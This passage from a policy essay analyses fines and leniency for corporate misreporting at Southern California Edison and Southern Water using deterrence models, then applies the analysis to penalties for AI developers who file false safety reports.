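| Customer satisfaction rewards | $28 million | $20 million |
| Health and safety rewards | $20 million | $15 million |
| Customers' money for staff bonuses | $32.7 million | None |
| **Fine** | **$30 million** | |

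Edison had to return the $80.7 million it had collected and pay a $30 million fine, so the break-even chance of detection was about 73%. That threshold rises to 79% if the gain also includes the $35 million Edison had claimed but not yet received. The fine was 37% of the money refunded. The equivalent for Southern Water, in a different country and a decade later, was similarly weak at 38%.

The size of Edison's true gain is uncertain. With honest figures, Edison might still have earned some of the rewards, in which case the refund was partly a punishment. It might instead have faced penalties, as the commission's own investigators argued. The investigators wanted Edison to pay the scheme's maximum penalties, $83 million, in addition to the refunds, but the commission refused.

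The judge who first heard the case thought the facts justified a $102 million fine, which would have lowered the break-even chance of being caught to 44%. He reduced the fine to $40 million because Edison had cooperated, and the commission reduced it again. The Los Angeles Times reported that Edison had proposed to pay $2.5 million and give up $49.4 million in rewards. On those terms, misreporting would have paid unless the company expected at least a 95% chance of being caught.

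To show that the $30 million fine was reasonable, the CPUC compared it with a case in which Pacific Bell, a telephone company, had overcharged customers by $34 million and paid a $15 million fine. It also calculated that $30 million over seven years was just under $12,000 a day, within the range the law allowed. These comparisons keep fines consistent, but if the earlier fines were too small to deter violations, the new ones will be too.

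### Lower penalties for companies that confess

Both regulators reduced their fines for good conduct after the event, and there is a theoretical case for doing so. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, compared two offers to somebody who has broken a rule. The offender can stay silent and face a sanction $s$ with probability $p$, or confess and pay a smaller sanction $r$ for certain. A person who cares only about the average cost will confess if

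$$r \le p\,s$$

Suppose the fine is £100 million and the chance of being caught is 30%. An offender who stays silent pays £30 million on average, so a regulator that charges £30 million or slightly less for a confession will get one. Breaking the rule costs as much as before, so deterrence is unchanged, but the regulator no longer has to investigate offenders who confess. Offenders who dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known amount instead of risking the full fine.

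The reduced sanction is only part of what the company would lose by confessing, since it would also face the clawback. If we take the judge's $102 million as the fine for an uncooperative Edison, confessing would have cost it $110.7 million (the $80.7 million refund and the $30 million fine), while staying silent risked $182.7 million. Confessing was cheaper only if Edison put its chance of being caught above 61%. A discount that looks generous as a share of the fine may therefore be too small to persuade a company to confess if it has a lot of money to return.

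Edison didn't face that choice in practice, because the whistleblower's letter had reached state regulators before the company approached the commission. Its chance of being caught was already close to 100%, so almost any discount was worth having. It received credit for what it did next. Edison examined every metric tied to rewards, including those nobody had complained about, gave up its legal right to keep its investigation report and interview notes private, and shared summaries of the interviews. The CPUC called two of its internal reports "models of thoroughness and cooperation" and wrote that harsher treatment might discourage other companies from doing the same.

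The discount was worthwhile for the commission because Edison supplied much of the evidence against its own managers. But the case shows only that leniency can help a regulator after somebody else has raised the alarm, not that it persuades companies to admit misconduct nobody suspects.

### How a higher fine can reduce honest reporting

A company that reports its own results can face one fine for a bad result and another for lying about it. If the fine for a bad result is too high relative to the fine for lying, raising it can make reports less honest. In *Truth or Consequences?*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) tried to explain why many companies obey pollution limits even though they can expect only small penalties for breaking them. They extended the standard model to include self-reporting and the regulator's power to enforce compliance. Under conditions they considered plausible, lowering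 the fine for breaking a limit increased compliance, and a fine of zero minimized the cost of enforcing a given level of pollution.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Let $f$ be the fine for a breach and $L$ the extra fine for hiding it. A company that admits the breach pays $f$. One that hides it pays $f + L$ with probability $p$. Honesty is cheaper when

$$f \le p\,(f + L)$$

Suppose a company that hides a breach has a 25% chance of being caught, and would then pay £20 million on top of the fine for the breach itself. If that fine is £10 million, reporting the breach costs £10 million and hiding it costs £7.5 million on average, so the company hides it. If the regulator cuts the fine for the breach to £4 million, reporting it costs £4 million and hiding it costs £6 million on average. The company then reports the breach, so the regulator learns of it and can order the company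 to fix the problem.

A low fine for breaches gives companies less reason to avoid them. This matters less when the regulator can quickly order repairs and the harm in the meantime is small, and more when a single breach could be disastrous. In that case, the regulator can set a high fine for breaches and still give companies a reason to report them, as long as the fine for hiding a breach is much higher.

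By contrast, Southern Water's sentence in July 2026 for its spills in Kent added nothing for the reporting offences, so in effect $L$ was zero. Concealment then never costs a company more than honesty, and on average costs less whenever it might succeed. The judge did reward good conduct. The figures in *Environment Agency v. Southern Water Services Limited Sentencing Remarks* (Johnson, 2026) imply that the fines would have totalled £13.5 million without any reductions. The judge took off about a fifth for remorse, improvements, cooperation and the company's own reports of some incidents, then a third of what remained for a guilty plea. But the calculation doesn't separate the credit for prompt reporting from the credit for remorse.

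### What happens when companies turn themselves in

The US Environmental Protection Agency has tried leniency on a large scale. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the agency reduces or waives penalties for sites that promptly disclose a violation, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The policy excludes violations that resemble other recent ones or that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 sites disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003, according to *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007).

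An early version of Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* examined sites covered by the Clean Air Act. It found that after sites confessed to violations, regulators scrutinised them less closely and their compliance records improved. The lighter scrutiny could itself explain the better records, since a less attentive inspector records fewer violations. A later version partly answers this objection by finding that these sites also had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, a measure that depends less directly on an inspector's leniency. The published version (2011) also found better environmental performance and concluded that the lighter enforcement was warranted.

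Companies chose whether to confess, so the ones that did may already have been planning to improve. The later version also found evidence of the benefits only at sites with clean records. That is a good reason to offer less leniency to a company like Southern Water than to a first offender.

Fear of inspection seems to matter as well. In related work, the same two researchers found that sites were more likely to report their own violations after an inspection or prosecution, or when the agency had singled them out for closer attention. Not every study has found this link, but the condition $r \le ps$ predicts it, because a discount is worth little to a company that does not expect to be caught. Toffel and Short also cite research by Pfaff and Sanchirico suggesting that the policy is a "bad deal" for companies with significant violations. Many of the disclosures concerned paperwork, such as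 missing reports or labels. A regulator that judged the programme by the number of disclosures could mistake many trivial ones for success.

### Companies that did it again

Paying a penalty did not stop Southern Water from offending again. In February 2008 Ofwat fined the company £20.3 million, almost all of it for deliberately misreporting customer-service data, and found a culture of manipulation and concealment. By 2010 staff in another part of the company were stopping the flow at treatment works to avoid failing samples.

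By July 2021 Southern Water had 168 convictions and cautions, and Johnson (2021) concluded in *Southern Water Sentencing Remarks* that fines in the hundreds of thousands or low millions of pounds had not changed its behaviour. The offences that led to the £90 million fine involved 6,971 discharges of untreated sewage over six years. The company also misreported spills at its Eastchurch works, consistently telling the Environment Agency that there were none although untreated sewage had escaped 257 times.

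The £90 million fine may have had more effect, but the evidence is thin. Three weeks after it, the company began another series of illegal discharges, to which it has since pleaded guilty, according to the Environment Agency's *Southern Water admits sea pollution* (2026). Three weeks is too short to rebuild pumping stations, so the new discharges are weak evidence of whether the fine worked. A better sign is that Southern Water cooperated fully with the next investigation, whereas in the earlier one its staff had refused to answer questions or hand over documents. By July 2026 Johnson saw "some, albeit slight" support for the company's claim to have changed. He also noted that even £10.7 million, the total fine before the discount for pleading guilty, was less than 1% of the company's investment spending in the previous year.

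Conditions attached to a penalty may change a company's behaviour more than the money does. Ofwat (2026) confirmed in February that Southern Water had met its 2019 commitments. The company had reviewed 293 treatment works, completed more than 1,000 repairs and other actions, and begun checking every year whether executives' incentives encouraged bad behaviour. Yet it still fell short of legal standards in other areas and had to make further commitments.

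Edison was also a repeat offender. In December 2015 the CPUC fined it $16.7 million for misleading the commission (Smith, 2015, *CPUC levies $16.7M fine on Southern California Edison*). From 2017 to 2019 Edison ran a programme that used customers' money to subsidise efficient light bulbs. It reported energy savings from bulbs shipped to small shops, but independent evaluators could not account for about 29.5 million of them. In 2022 the CPUC ordered Edison to return $76.1 million of programme money and $6.8 million in shareholder rewards, and fined it $19.06 million for filing savings figures that it knew or should have known were misleading (*Decision Ordering Remedies for Southern California Edison Company's Mismanagement*, 2022).

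The basic condition doesn't explain this case well. Shareholders stood to keep only $6.8 million in rewards and lost about $102 million when the commission acted, so deliberate misreporting would have paid only if the chance of detection was below 7%. It is hard to believe that anybody made this calculation. Consultants hired by Edison's parent company found no evidence of fraud, but they found that staff at various levels knew shops had too many bulbs and that the company had carried out no inspections for the 2018 programme until early 2019. Fines remedy this kind of neglect only if they persuade directors to pay for better checks.

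Edison was also less forthcoming than in 2004. San Diego Gas & Electric, which had the same problem, promptly hired an independent investigator at its shareholders' expense and reached a settlement. Edison took more than a year to arrange an outside investigation, and the CPUC cited this delay as a reason for a larger fine. Consumer advocates had asked for $98 million, using the same percentage as in 2008, when Edison was fined 29% of the $102 million that the facts would have justified. Edison had received that reduction for cooperating, which it did not do in the later case.

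The two repeat offenders show that a penalty in the tens of millions did not reliably change a large utility's behavior. They can't show how many other companies the fines deterred, since a company that decides against misreporting leaves no record. Regulators can also reduce $b$, which may cost less than raising $p$ or $F$. The Environment Agency now requires water companies to reschedule a sample if no water is flowing, which removes most of what Southern Water gained by stopping the flow.

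### Prosecuting individuals

A fine on a company falls on its shareholders, and sometimes indirectly on its customers. The manager who arranged the false report may have collected a bonus and left years earlier. Edison had to refund money that had gone into employees' bonuses, but it punished no senior managers. Prison changes the calculation because the manager has to serve the sentence personally. A manager might risk a £90 million fine for the company to protect a £20,000 bonus, but is less likely to risk several years in jail.

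In July 2026, England's Environment Agency announced in *EA commences criminal proceedings against Southern Water* that four former Southern Water employees, including a former chief executive, face a charge of conspiracy to defraud the agency and Ofwat by creating artificial no-flow events between 2012 and 2017. The maximum sentence is ten years. Three other people and the company face charges of breaching environmental permits. No court has yet decided whether any of the allegations are true.

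The case also shows how slow and uncertain prosecution can be. The alleged conduct ended almost nine years before the announcement, and the agency first had to establish in the High Court that it could prosecute fraud as well as environmental crimes. The size of the gain is also disputed. According to Peters & Peters' *Southern Water faces Environmental Agency criminal proceedings* (2026), the agency alleges that the company avoided about £45 million in penalties by its own assessment, and possibly more, while Ofwat put the figure at £75 million.

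Prosecutors may also find it easier to convict junior staff than the people who instruct them. During the investigation that led to the £90 million fine, employees who obstructed officers said they were following instructions from managers or the company's solicitor. Courts convicted three of them but acquitted the company of the same offence. The threat of prison can also deter the people who know most from speaking. A junior employee who helped falsify a record may be a regulator's best witness, but will probably come forward only with some assurance of leniency.

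### Fines for AI developers

American laws on frontier AI set much smaller fines than the utilities faced, even though the AI companies are far larger. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Illinois and New York allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

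Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). That is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute.

| | Maximum fine | Time Anthropic needs to sell that much |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes |
| Illinois and New York | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes |
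| European Union | 3% of worldwide turnover | 11 days |

Suppose a false safety report let a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million. The state penalties are fines with no formula for recovering that gain, so the developer might keep it even if caught. Misreporting would then pay whenever the gain $b$ exceeds the chance of detection $p$ times the fine $F$, or $b > pF$. A $1 million fine couldn't deter this false report even if detection were certain. For a developer with annual revenue at Anthropic's recent rate, the European maximum would be about $2 billion, enough to make the report unprofitable if the chance of detection was above 5%. If the early release was worth $1 billion, the chance would have to be above about 50%. Regulators may fine less than the maximum, though, as both Ofwat and the CPUC did.

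How courts count violations could matter more than the maximum penalties in American law. A false system card might count as one violation, one per false statement, or one per day it stays on the website. The CPUC faced this question when it fined the telephone company Qwest for switching customers' service without authorisation. Counting by day would have produced a fine of $2 million to $4 million, but the commission counted more than 8,000 separate violations and imposed $20.3 million. A state attorney general could argue for a similar approach against an AI developer, but the developer's lawyers would contest it, and no court has ruled on it yet.

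The caps also don't vary with the size of the company. In California, a developer with $600 million in revenue faces the same maximum as one with $60 billion. In the Kent case, by contrast, Johnson multiplied the guideline fines by 2.5 because Southern Water was far larger than the companies the guidelines were written for.

The state laws also do not set a higher maximum fine for lying than for failing to follow a safety framework. If a developer faced $1 million for a breach and a further $1 million for hiding it, honesty would cost less only if the chance of detection was more than 50%. Fines depend on the severity of the violation, so a court could fine a developer much less if it confessed. A state could encourage confession by publishing a discount in advance and setting a much higher maximum for concealment. The higher maximum would matter more, because these companies are too rich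 to confess for a saving of, say, $500,000.

### Larger sanctions than a fine

An AI developer can lose far more from having its model kept off the market than from a fine. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the market, as Stan reported. American export controls kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. That was not a penalty for misreporting, but it can be used to estimate what a withdrawal might cost. A developer with sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would lose about $350 million in revenue if a withdrawal of that length cut its sales by a tenth.

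Restricting access also comes closer to removing the gain from misreporting, and no court has to estimate what the false data were worth. A developer that misreports to release a model early would lose the sales it was trying to bring forward. Similarly, the Japanese regulator suspended the review that Chubu's earthquake data were supposed to help the company pass.

A regulator may hesitate to use a power as severe as restricting access to a model, especially one that hospitals and businesses depend on, and developers know this. If they do believe the threat, they have more reason to hide a bad result, just as a high fine for a breach can discourage a company from admitting one. A regulator could reduce this problem by restricting access when a developer files a false report and responding more gently when it discloses a bad result itself.

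Reputation probably matters more to AI developers than to utilities, because a business can often switch to another AI model within days, while a household in Kent can't choose another sewage company. But the threat of losing customers works only if they care whether safety reports are true, and many may care more about price and ability. Anthropic has also told investors about its safety thresholds in a securities filing, and a developer that misleads investors can face lawsuits over their losses, which could far exceed $1 million.

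Developers may also have to compensate people whom their models harm, which gives them a reason to find dangers before release. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the sanction likewise can't exceed the offender's wealth. The threat of compensation is therefore too weak on its own for the worst catastrophes, however large the developer is.

No AI developer appears to have paid a penalty under any of these laws by early December 2026. xAI broke its own limit on dishonesty before California's act took effect. The European Commission gained its power to fine only in August, and the penalties in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. California is suing OpenAI for civil penalties and changes in the company's conduct, but under older laws. Developers deciding how candid to be therefore have almost no record from which to estimate $p$ or $F$.
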